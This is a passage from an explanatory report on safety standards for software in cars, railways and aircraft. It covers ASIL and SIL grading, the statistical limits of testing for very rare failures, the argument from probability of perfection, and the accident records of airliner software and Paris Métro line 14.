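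Severity, from S0 to S3, measures how badly people could be hurt. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car is by then 12 metres per second slower than the vehicle behind, and the gap has shrunk by 9 metres. Even if the second driver then brakes just as hard, the difference in speed stays the same and the remaining 21 metres close in less than two seconds. The vehicle behind hits the car at a relative speed of about 43 km/h, which could kill someone, especially if that vehicle is a motorcycle, so the engineers choose S3.

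Exposure, graded from E0 to E4, measures how often the situation arises. Many people spend a good part of their driving time following another vehicle closely on a fast road. If this takes up more than a tenth of driving time, the grade is E4.

Controllability, graded from C0 to C3, measures whether the people involved could avoid the harm. Here that depends on the driver behind, and the grade is C3 if fewer than nine in ten such drivers would avoid the collision.

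ISO 26262 gives the ASIL in a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. The other rows below change the situation or the system.

| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a motorway with a vehicle close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
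| The same, if engineers judge close following to be rarer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| A weaker system that can brake only at half strength for two seconds | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Full braking in slow town traffic, with light injuries at worst | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | ASIL A |

The inputs to this arithmetic are judgements. ISO 26262 gives examples to guide them, but two companies could grade the same malfunction differently, and the one that chooses the lower grade saves money. The system has to meet the highest grade given for any situation, so the milder case in town traffic does not reduce the requirement set by the motorway case.

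### What ISO 26262 then requires

The engineers derive a safety goal from the hazard, in this case that the car must not brake hard without cause. The goal is graded D, and so are the requirements that follow from it, unless the engineers divide the work between independent parts. They might let the brake controller cut off any request from the radar software that is too strong or lasts too long. If the controller meets ASIL D and the radar software can't interfere with it, the radar software can have a lower grade for this hazard. This resembles the small separate monitor that Rushby recommends for aircraft. It works well for unintended braking because the safe response is to release the brakes and leave the driver in charge.

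For software, the standard lists methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each grade. In unit testing, for instance, it recommends MC/DC at grades A to C and highly recommends it at D. It highly recommends branch coverage, in which tests take every outcome of each decision, from B upwards. A team that omits highly recommended methods has to justify its choice. The standard also limits dangerous random hardware failures, with a target at ASIL D of fewer than one in a hundred million hours. It sets no such target for software, because software doesn't wear out at random as a chip does.

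ISO 26262 also requires makers to assemble a safety case. At ASIL D, someone independent of the developing department must assess whether the system is safe, but that person may work for the same company.

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that the car standard ISO 26262, unlike DO-178C, includes its own method of analysing hazards. But that method covers only failures of the systems that the maker has decided to build. The standard does not address whether to fit electronic stability control in the first place, though that decision might matter more for safety.

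ISO 26262 also does not cover a system that works exactly as designed and still gets the situation wrong. For example, a car's radar might mistake a metal bridge for a stationary lorry even though no component has failed. The industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for these hazards, which matter most in self-driving cars.

### The law behind the car standard

ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which mostly set performance tests for the finished vehicle, such as how quickly it must stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. It buys and tests some vehicles, collects complaints and investigates possible defects.

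The strongest legal pressure on car software comes from the duty to recall. A maker that finds a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. This duty applies even if the vehicle passes every federal test, so software that brakes for no reason can lead to a recall without breaking any software rule. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses, and can seek fines for late reporting. A maker may also follow ISO 26262 because its customers demand it or to help defend itself in court, but the statute gives it no automatic protection for doing so.

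In the European Union and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UN regulations on steering and braking require the maker to explain how its complex electronic systems stay safe when something fails, and a technical service examines the explanation and tests the vehicle on the authority's behalf. The regulations do not generally make ISO 26262 compulsory, but makers commonly use the documents they produce under it as evidence. Another UN regulation requires makers to have a system for managing software updates and to ask the authority to reassess the approval when an update affects it.

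### Interlocking and automatic train protection

A railway interlocking prevents signallers from setting up routes that would bring trains into conflict. Before a signal can turn green for a train to cross a junction, the interlocking must check that no other train occupies the track, move the points (the movable rails) into position and lock them there. While the route is set, the interlocking rejects any request for a conflicting one. Nineteenth-century engineers did this with metal bars that blocked the signallers' levers. Electrical relays took over much of the work, and computers began to replace relays in the late 1970s.

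Automatic train protection makes drivers obey signals, which an interlocking can't do. It compares the train's speed with the distance to the point where the train must stop. A train travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 160 km/h (about 44 metres per second) and a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, that is about 1.4 kilometres. The on-board computer keeps recalculating the maximum safe speed, with margins for slippery rails and brake delays, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. In the more advanced forms of the European Train Control System, the train receives its permission to proceed by radio instead of from signals beside the track.

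Unlike an aircraft in flight, a train can stop when something fails, and railway engineers design equipment so that most faults lead to a stop. If a wire breaks in a train-detection circuit, the track appears occupied and the signal stays red. If a train's brake pipe loses pressure, the brakes come on. Some systems run two computers side by side and shut down into this safe state if their outputs differ. Many installations use three computers and follow the majority, so that one broken computer does not halt traffic.

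As in aircraft, duplication does not help against a programming error that all the computers share. Ericsson's early computer interlockings reduced that risk by running two separately written programs and comparing the results. Stopping trains is not entirely safe either. When a signal sticks at red, staff may have to authorise drivers to pass it, temporarily doing the interlocking's job themselves, and passengers may be stuck in a tunnel. Still, some of railway signalling's good record may come from being able to stop trains when something fails, rather than from the rules.

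### Safety integrity level 4 and the independent assessor

European standards give railway functions a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. The tolerable rate of dangerous failure for a SIL 4 function is between once in a hundred million hours and once in a billion hours. Interlockings and automatic train protection normally need SIL 4, because one wrong green signal could cause a collision. The rate applies to the function as a whole. Its software gets the same level, which determines the methods developers should use. Following those methods does not demonstrate that the software achieves the rate.

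EN 50716 sets out these methods. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, published it in 2023 to replace EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on board trains. Most operating experience so far is with software built to EN 50128 or earlier rules. Like ISO 26262, EN 50716 grades techniques by how strongly it recommends them at each level, and developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended one. At the two highest levels, the people who verify and validate the software can't be those who designed or wrote it. EN 50128 already highly recommended formal methods at these levels, and some suppliers have mathematically proved properties of their train software.

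Suppliers use the same interlocking program in many places and add data that describe the local tracks, points and signals. An error in the data could allow two conflicting routes even if the program were perfect, so engineers check the data for each site separately and test the installation against the local plan.

An assessor independent of the development team reviews the evidence and judges whether the software is fit for its purpose. For signalling, the supplier also writes a safety case under a companion standard, EN 50129. The supplier can reuse one safety case for the general product and write a further one for each installation, whereas regulators approve aircraft software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine.

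In the European Union, an independent assessment body must report on significant changes to a railway, and a public authority must authorise new signalling or a new type of train before it enters service. EU technical rules for the common train control system cite the CENELEC standards by name, which makes the standards close to law for that system. For other signalling, national authorities and the railways that buy the equipment usually insist on the standards. A supplier therefore has to satisfy both the regulator and a small number of expert customers who can refuse delivery.

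### The four regimes compared

Strict laws and strict standards do not always go together. American carmakers follow ISO 26262 though no statute requires it, while American law requires a medical pump maker to run a quality system but lets it choose its software standard. Anyone testing the causal claim therefore needs to say whether "regulation" means the standard, approval before sale or the threat of penalties afterwards.

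| | Aircraft | Medical devices | Cars | Railway signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | The FAA and EU authorities write the law; RTCA and EUROCAE write DO-178C | Congress, the FDA and the EU write the law; international bodies write ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 | NHTSA, the EU and UN bodies write the law; ISO writes ISO 26262 | The EU and national governments write the law; CENELEC writes EN 50716 |
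| Whether it binds | The safety regulations bind; DO-178C is one accepted way to comply | US law makes ISO 13485 binding; IEC 62304 is optional | Vehicle safety rules bind; ISO 26262 is voluntary in US law and not generally compulsory in Europe | Authorisation is compulsory; EU train control rules name the CENELEC standards, and buyers usually require them elsewhere |
| Who checks | The authority, in the US largely through engineers inside the manufacturer | FDA reviewers and inspectors; notified bodies in the EU | The maker itself in the US; approval authorities and technical services in Europe | An independent assessor, then a public authority |
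| Before or after sale | Before the aircraft enters service, with oversight afterwards | Before sale for Class III and most Class II devices, with inspections afterwards | Mainly after sale in the US; before and after in Europe | Before the system enters service, with oversight afterwards |
| What happens after a failure | Makers report serious faults; the authority can order repairs or ground the fleet; independent investigators examine accidents | Makers report deaths and serious injuries and usually start recalls; the FDA can order one | Makers must recall and repair defective vehicles; regulators can compel them | Staff stop trains or slow them down; the authority can restrict the system; independent investigators examine serious accidents |

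## What testing and proof can show about very rare failures

Before anyone travels on an aircraft or railway where software controls a critical function, engineers need reason to believe that the software will meet the limit on dangerous failures. The strictest limit, for a catastrophic failure in an airliner, is about one per billion flight hours.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Rushby explains the aviation figure with a calculation. Suppose 100 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, making 100 kinds of failure. If no such failure is to be expected in the life of the fleet, all 100 kinds together must occur no more than once in ten million hours, so each may occur no more than once in a billion hours.

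European guidance derives the same number from accident history. Before airliners relied heavily on software, they had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. The guidance again divides the resulting rate, one per ten million hours, among 100 kinds of failure, which allows each kind one per billion hours.

The figure is less strict than it looks. If all 100 failures occurred as often as the limit allows, the fleet would have one catastrophe in its lifetime on average. Fleets have also grown. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014 (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*). Regulators have still kept the figure as an aid to engineering judgement.

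### How long a test would have to run

If a program fails at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). That chance drops to 5% when rt is about 3. So a tester who sees no failures in 3/r hours can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, because a program with a higher rate would fail during such a test at least 95% of the time.

| Claim: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running day and night |
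|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Ten test rigs could support the claim in the top row in about four months, but no affordable number could support the one in the bottom row. A failure during the test lengthens it, because the engineers will fix the program and the hours already run will apply only to the old version.

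In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating. Programs usually become more reliable as bugs are removed, so testers can plot the failure rate after each repair and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The equivalent figures for the experiment's other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates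 assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Systems that act rarely take less time to test. If a program receives one input an hour and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to about 32 years. A flight-control program reads its sensors ten times a second or more, so testers can't save time this way.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered how well a program's past reliability predicts its future reliability. Suppose an assessor knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is then T/(T + t). When t equals T, this is one half, so a long failure-free run gives only even odds of another run as long. For a 99% chance that a fleet will fly ten million hours without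 a software failure, the assessor would first need 990 million failure-free hours.

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. But sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a thousand hours of testing in calm weather reveal little about how a system handles a storm. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independent tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Choosing realistic tests is even harder for an AI agent, because nobody lists its tasks in advance.

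Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini review their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accept that this has moved the limits on what testing can show. But the more tests engineers run, the more the result depends on whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is right. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that readers credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They set no such limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the money available.

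The limit is on what anyone can show in advance, and the software may be much more reliable than that. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, gives the example of an airliner with 100 critical systems, each shown by testing to fail catastrophically less than once in 10,000 hours. If each system failed once in 10,000 hours, the world's jets, which flew about 50 million hours a year, would have 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of fatal accidents from all causes was around 40 a year.

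### Why several versions do not escape the limit

Since no one can test a single program for long enough to show that it almost never fails, designers might have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. Butler and Finelli considered a case where each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, a rate that testers could confirm in about five weeks. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about once in a hundred hours.

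It is reasonable to assume that chips in separate boxes wear out independently, but not that people make mistakes in reasoning independently. In *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues use models in which some situations are harder to program for than others. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, and each of two programs fails in a tenth of the hard situations, independently of the other, and never elsewhere. Each program then fails once in 10,000 situations. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail together once in 100 million, but they fail together once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. The second program still helps, since the pair fails a tenth as often as either program alone. Experiments with separately written versions have also found many more shared failures than independence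 predicts.

Testers can't establish that program versions fail independently by watching for shared failures. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours should, if independent, fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Ruling out rare shared failures takes as many hours as testing one very reliable program.

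### Evidence of correctness and a target for failures

Aviation's rules limit how often failures may occur, but DO-178C requires evidence that the software is correct, with more evidence at higher levels. None of its 71 objectives for Level A measures how often the software fails. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear how more evidence that the code matches its requirements could show that failures are rarer. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the position of DO-178B as being that a very low failure probability is required, that nobody can prove it has been achieved, and that some insufficient method will be used instead. They report that some people called this a caricature.

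The same question applies to the railway grades, which follow the pattern of IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems that ties recommended practices to failure rates. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the standard's users still did not agree on what they could claim about a system built to a given level.

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thinks it is infeasible to show that standards lower accident rates, because engineers' skill, management and tools also affect safety. He suggests judging a standard by how much it reduces doubt about whether the safety requirements are complete and whether the software meets them. Experts could then examine whether a standard's higher levels remove more doubt than its lower ones. But knowing how much doubt a standard removes is not enough to predict failures.

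### Reasoning from the chance of no fault at all

Littlewood, Rushby, Strigini and others supply that step. They ask how likely it is that the software contains no dangerous fault. Rushby calls such software perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A program that meets its written requirements is correct, but it may not be perfect if those aren't the requirements the engineers should have written. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor might think it 99% likely, and more likely for Level A software than for Level C.

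The chance that a program has no faults makes a large difference over a long period. Suppose one program is 99% likely to be fault-free and, if it does have a fault, fails on one flight in 10,000. The chance that it fails on its first flight is 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. A second program certainly has a fault and fails on one flight in a million. The two are equally risky on the first flight. Over 60 million flights, the second program is practically certain to fail, with about 60 failures on average. The first has a 99% chance of never failing, because software without a fault does not wear out.

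If p is the probability that the program is fault-free and q the chance that a faulty one fails on any flight, the chance of n flights without failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Nobody knows q, so Rushby and colleagues assume the value that gives the worst prediction. The table applies their method to a program that has just completed 1,000 test flights without failing.

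| Belief before the tests that the program is fault-free | Worst-case chance of failure in the next 1,000 flights | Worst-case chance that it ever fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.025% | 0.1% |

An assessor who knows only how long the software has run without failure has only even odds that it will run as long again without failing. A prior belief of 99% lowers the risk of failure to one in 400. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification works. Assurance and flight tests give enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. They offered this in 2014 as a theory to test, and proposed asking certifiers whether it seemed plausible.

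The 99% figure is the weakest point. It could come from experience with earlier programs, an approach that *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops. But the rule of three applies to programs as well as hours. To be 95% confident that fewer than one program in 100 has a dangerous fault, an assessor needs about 300 similar programs that have never failed dangerously, and some of those may still contain a fault that hasn't yet caused a failure. A 99% chance is also not enough for a whole aircraft. If 100 critical functions each had a program that was 99% likely to be fault-free, the aircraft would contain one dangerous fault on average.

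Rushby doubts that Level A limits imperfect programs to anything close to one in a billion, the rate the aviation target would imply if every imperfect program were bound to fail. Incidents in service suggested to him that recent software failed perhaps once in ten million hours, or more often. He thinks it plausible that the massive testing of complete aircraft systems keeps the failure probability of faulty software below one in 1,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about one imperfect program in 10,000. By this rough estimate, an aircraft with 100 such programs would have a 1% chance of containing a fault.

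The idea that a program may be perfect is easier to defend when the program is very simple. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and has a known failure rate, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B is either perfect or not, regardless of which situations are hard for A.

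The assessor's estimates for the two channels can still be linked. For example, someone who has misunderstood the hazard will be too optimistic about both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem, which the earlier result left open, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Bishop proposes lowering the estimated accident rate by accounting for repairs, without relying on perfection. In his example, avionics software contains one dangerous fault, each failure gives engineers a one in ten chance of finding and fixing it, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident because backups and pilots usually cope. On average, the fault then causes ten failures before engineers fix it, and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. That assumes the fleet stays on the ground during each attempt at repair. If aircraft keep flying through a three-month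 repair, the figure rises to 0.021 accidents, or about one per 800 million hours in a fleet that grows for five years.

Bishop concedes that certification bodies do not accept this kind of argument, and that early passengers might bear more risk than later ones. His result is also sensitive to the figures he estimated. With ten dangerous faults, for example, the expected number of accidents would be ten times as high. The method works only where most failures are survivable and someone investigates them.

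### What proof adds and what it assumes

A formal proof covers every input, so it does not depend on accumulating test hours. It is also direct evidence that a fault is absent, which the argument from perfection requires.

But a proof applies only to the description engineers gave the proving tool. The computer runs machine code, which is produced from that description through several translations. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on how to improve IEC 61508, lists what can go wrong in between. Engineers may change the design after proving it. The tool that generates source code from the design may be faulty, and so may the compiler that turns source code into machine code. Someone may have altered the processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that determine how it carries out each command. The program may also divide by zero or produce a number too large for the space reserved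 for it, although mature techniques can rule out such errors.

Engineers can close some of these gaps by proving that each translation preserves the meaning of the step before it. Compilers for aircraft software usually lack formal qualification, which is one reason DO-178B required extensive tests on the executable program as well as checks on the source code. A proof of the program does not prevent hardware failures, so the aircraft still needs spare computers.

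The proving tool may have bugs too. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without those figures, an assessor can only guess how much a proof should raise the probability of perfection.

Gaps in the requirements are the hardest to close. Formal methods help, because writing a requirement in mathematical language forces engineers to decide what it means. The chapter's example is the rule that a door must not be shut after the horse has bolted. An engineer who formalises it has to decide which door is meant if there are two, and whether a horse that has just started to run counts as having bolted. Tools can then check that the rules are consistent and cover every dangerous situation the chosen terms can describe. But if the oil in the hinges gives off poisonous fumes when the door moves, and nobody thought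 to mention the oil, no proof will reveal the danger.

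## The accident record of aircraft and railway software

Neither tests nor proofs can show in advance that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. The best evidence that some programs come close is their record in service. For aircraft, people usually sum up that record in one sentence, whose wording has changed over 15 years.

Rushby wrote in 2011 that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". He was describing airlines and airspace run to North American and Western European standards, and he noted lesser accidents and incidents. In 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, Daniels wrote that "no hull loss accidents in passenger service have been ascribed to software failure". A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing. In April 2026, *Bounding the Black Box* repeated that to date there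 were "no recorded commercial aircraft crashes attributed to a failure in software" certified under DO-178, citing only Rushby's paper, which appeared seven years before the first 737 MAX crash.

### What "ascribed to software" leaves out

Investigators often find several causes for one accident. After a Korean Air jet crashed in Guam in 1997, they partly blamed wrong settings in a ground database, according to Rushby. Ground systems have traditionally had their own approval rules, so a count of failures in DO-178 software would not include this one.

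The wording also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. Daniels cites a compendium of computer-related incidents in which most cases were of this kind. One was the Lufthansa A320 that ran off a runway in Warsaw in 1993. Two people died and the aircraft was destroyed, but Daniels could still report no hull losses from software failure because the program had met its requirements. The two 737 MAX crashes, in which the software acted on false sensor readings, can be left out of the count in the same way, though they are included under Rushby's stricter idea of perfect software.

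An accident without an agreed cause isn't evidence for or against the reliability of software. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) describes the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing all but one of the 242 people on board. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) omits the crash because its cause was still officially undetermined, so it lists no hull losses for the 787. A count of zero therefore depends on how people classify accidents, and Boeing's categories, such as loss of control in flight, don't include one for software.

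The claim is about crashes, not software failures. Rushby roughly estimates that recent software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often. That rate is compatible with no crashes because backup systems and pilots usually cope with the failures. Daniels sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope. If he is right, the same software could have a worse crash record in future.

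The record also leaves out some of software's benefits. Disoriented pilots used to fly sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain, and these accidents caused half of all aviation deaths. According to Rushby, a warning system that only software makes possible has largely eliminated these accidents.

### What the flight hours can support

Boeing counts 1,969 million flight hours by commercial jets since 1959, including 78.3 million in 2025. The figures cover jets heavier than about 27 tonnes and exclude those built in the former Soviet Union and China. If no failures occur in T hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour. If two occur, the limit is about 6.3/T.

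Only some of the 1,969 million hours should count, because the early jets carried almost no software that could cause a crash. Boeing does not report the hours flown with such software separately, so the table uses three assumptions about how many there were. The limits apply to all the programs on an aircraft together.

| Flight hours assumed to count | Limit if software caused no crashes | Limit if software caused the two MAX crashes |
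|---|---|---|
| 1,969 million (all of them) | 1.5 per billion hours | 3.2 per billion hours |
| 1,000 million | 3 per billion hours | 6.3 per billion hours |
| 500 million | 6 per billion hours | 12.6 per billion hours |

On the middle assumption and at 2025 traffic levels, the rate of software crashes could be as high as about one every four years, even with a record of zero. With the MAX crashes included, it could be as high as one every two years. Adding Warsaw and Guam would raise the upper limit to about 9 per billion hours. All these figures are well below the 100 per billion hours allowed under European guidance for system failures of every kind. The fleet's overall record is therefore very good, even if critics choose which crashes to count.

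An average over all jets can hide one dangerous type. Boeing lists 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures for the 737 MAX, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. That rate and the average flight length imply that the MAX has flown roughly 17 million hours, so its two crashes amount to about one per nine million hours. The limit for a single kind of catastrophic failure is one per billion hours. The MAX's crash rate was much higher before the fleet was grounded, because most of its flight hours came after Boeing had corrected the software. The two crashes killed 346 of the 1,115 people who died aboard jets from 2016 to 2025, by Boeing's count.

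The calculation also depends on past flights being a fair sample of future ones. Rushby reports that flight software has doubled in size about every two years. If faults per line stay the same, failures will become more common as programs grow, unless the new software prevents more accidents than it causes.

### The railway record and Paris line 14

Nobody seems to publish worldwide operating hours for computer interlockings or train protection, so there is no railway figure comparable to Boeing's. Accidents have exposed faults in railway signalling. In 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, China, killing 40 people, and the official inquiry found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment. In 2019, two Hong Kong metro trains collided during a night-time test of a new signalling system, which investigators traced to a software error. The evidence for very reliable railway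 software comes from individual systems that their operators have described in detail.

The best documented example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains as little as 85 seconds apart. Its operator, RATP, required the supplier, Matra Transport, to develop the train protection software with the B method. In this method, engineers first write a mathematical model of what the software must do, such as never letting a train move into a stretch of track that another train occupies. They then add detail in steps. At each step, a tool called Atelier B generates small theorems, called proof obligations, that must be true for the more detailed model to agree with the previous one. The last model is close enough to a program for another tool to translate it into source code.

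*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that the models had about 115,000 lines in 1,150 components. They produced 27,800 proof obligations, and the engineers proved them all. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, people had to guide the tool through 8.1% of the proofs, or about 2,250, and this took 7.1 person-months. The translator then produced 86,000 lines of code in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work.

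Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, reported that nobody had found a bug in the Line 14 software after the proofs, in testing or in nine years of service, and that it was still at version 1.0. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, wrote that the software had not needed any modification since it entered service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* makes a similar claim for more than 25 years of operation. None of these sources is neutral, because CLEARSY, where Lecomte works, distributes Atelier B, and RATP paid to turn it into an industrial tool. But the line is a public railway, where a dangerous failure would be hard to hide.

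The claim that testing found nothing is harder to accept as it stands. Instead of relying on the supplier's proofs, RATP's engineers built their own models of the safety functions, derived tests from them and ran about 5,000 on a simulator. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* lists 400 safety remarks on the software specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety software, and reports that the safety-critical ones were all corrected before the final version. The remarks on the specifications fit Lecomte's account, because the proofs took the specifications as given. The 110 anomalies are harder to reconcile with it. They may come from early versions that engineers had not finished proving, but Boulanger does not date them. In any case, part of the credit for line 14 belongs to RATP, which checked the supplier's work again by a different method.

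Line 14's record is also weaker statistical evidence than its fame suggests. Even if all 19 of its original trains had run 20 hours a day from 1998 to 2016, they would have logged only about 2.5 million train-hours. The absence of dangerous failures in that time shows only that the rate is below about one in 800,000 hours, while SIL 4 requires one in 100 million or lower. Smaller trials provide even less evidence. Lecomte describes platform-door controllers that handled 96,000 trains in eight months without a fault, which shows only that faults affect fewer than one train in 32,000. For line 14, the proofs are therefore a stronger reason for confidence than the years of service. Those years still add some evidence, because the program stayed unchanged throughout and running it could have exposed an error in the specification.

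Another RATP project hints at how the software would have fared without proof. In the late 1980s, RATP installed SACEM, its first software-based train control system. After engineers had validated SACEM's software by testing, trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then did proofs by hand and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years since.

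RATP has also analysed finished software from its suppliers, using a method that proves safety properties whatever development process the supplier used. EN 50128 allows suppliers to rely on testing alone, and European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring the B method. According to Bonvoisin, every analysis revealed unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed, and engineers could fix them before the software entered service. Bonvoisin heads the department responsible for this work and does not say how many bugs it found or how serious they were. His account suggests that suppliers can complete the usual validation and still deliver unsafe software, and that a customer with the skill to check it can make a large difference.

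### Whether the standards deserve the credit

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway argue that a good safety record in an industry with strict standards does not show that the standards work. They quote a researcher who believed that standards had been "proven in some industries (such as aviation) to have lowered accident rates dramatically", but find this unconvincing because correlation is not causation. Very careful developers may follow the standard and also write safe software, and their care may be what prevents the accidents. Before writing the paper, Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to assess such standards, where several people thought that the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without the standards.

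They also point out that nobody has measured the correlation. Accidents are so rare that many applications haven't run for long enough to reveal a rate. Standards have also changed over the years, and anecdotes about lenient assessors suggest that firms have not all had to meet the same demands. Showing that each requirement in a standard prevents a known problem doesn't prove that the standard works either. For example, a standard can require good configuration management, without which testing is unreliable, and still fail because some other condition is missing that nobody has recognised. And a standard that worked for older, simpler systems might not work for more complex or more autonomous ones.

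Before anyone can measure whether a standard works, they have to decide what "works" means. Graydon and Holloway found no widely agreed definition and collected four candidates:

- The standard limits the uncertainty in a claim about the software, by making it likelier that someone spots a dangerous mistake before the system enters service.
- It prevents or catches particular mistakes, ideally those that have caused the greatest risk in the past.
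- It makes developers more competent, either by teaching them good practice or by keeping incompetent firms out of the business.
- It gives certifiers leverage, because they can withhold approval until developers adopt a safer design or better methods.

The choice of definition affects the causal claim. If a standard works mainly by keeping out weak firms, its specific requirements may hardly matter as long as they are hard to meet. If it works by giving certifiers leverage, it would achieve little without an authority that can refuse approval. Graydon and Holloway add that some of these definitions need separate versions for correctness and for safety.

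A proper study would face practical obstacles whichever definition it used. Companies may refuse to release their defect records for fear of competitors or lawsuits. The records may not be comparable, since one firm may log every defect and another only those it finds after unit testing. Researchers could control the conditions in an experiment, but students are poor substitutes for professional developers, and few professionals can volunteer enough time to build anything realistic. Testing a standard's requirements one by one would miss any that work only in combination. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymise company data, that standards committees could define success for themselves, and that employers could lend staff for experiments. They compare relying on an untested standard to an experiment in which people find out only later whether the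 systems are safe.

Daniels cites one comparison of the two levels. Andy German ran automatic checks on source code for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A, the stricter level, and Level B. This is weak evidence against the standard, because the two levels have almost the same objectives and German's checks could find only some kinds of error.

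Given Graydon and Holloway's objection, the fact that these industries have both standards and good safety records does not establish that the standards produced the records. Graydon and Holloway say that too little is known to decide whether the standards are useful. Their objection does not affect the feasibility claim, since the aircraft fly safely whatever the reason.

Daniels accepts that DO-178B appears to work extremely well, but says nobody knows why. People who want to reduce costs argue that some of its objectives are unnecessary. Daniels warns that without an explanation, "we could stop doing something that really matters" and might discover the mistake only through an accident. Rushby, for example, worries about replacing MC/DC with a cheaper test.

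The warning gives regulators good reason to be cautious about cutting the aircraft standard, but no reason to think that every part of it is useful. Regulators in a new industry would also have trouble copying the regime. They can't reproduce everything about aviation, and without knowing what made aircraft software safe, they could copy all 71 objectives and still leave out what mattered.

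## Recalls of medical devices and cars

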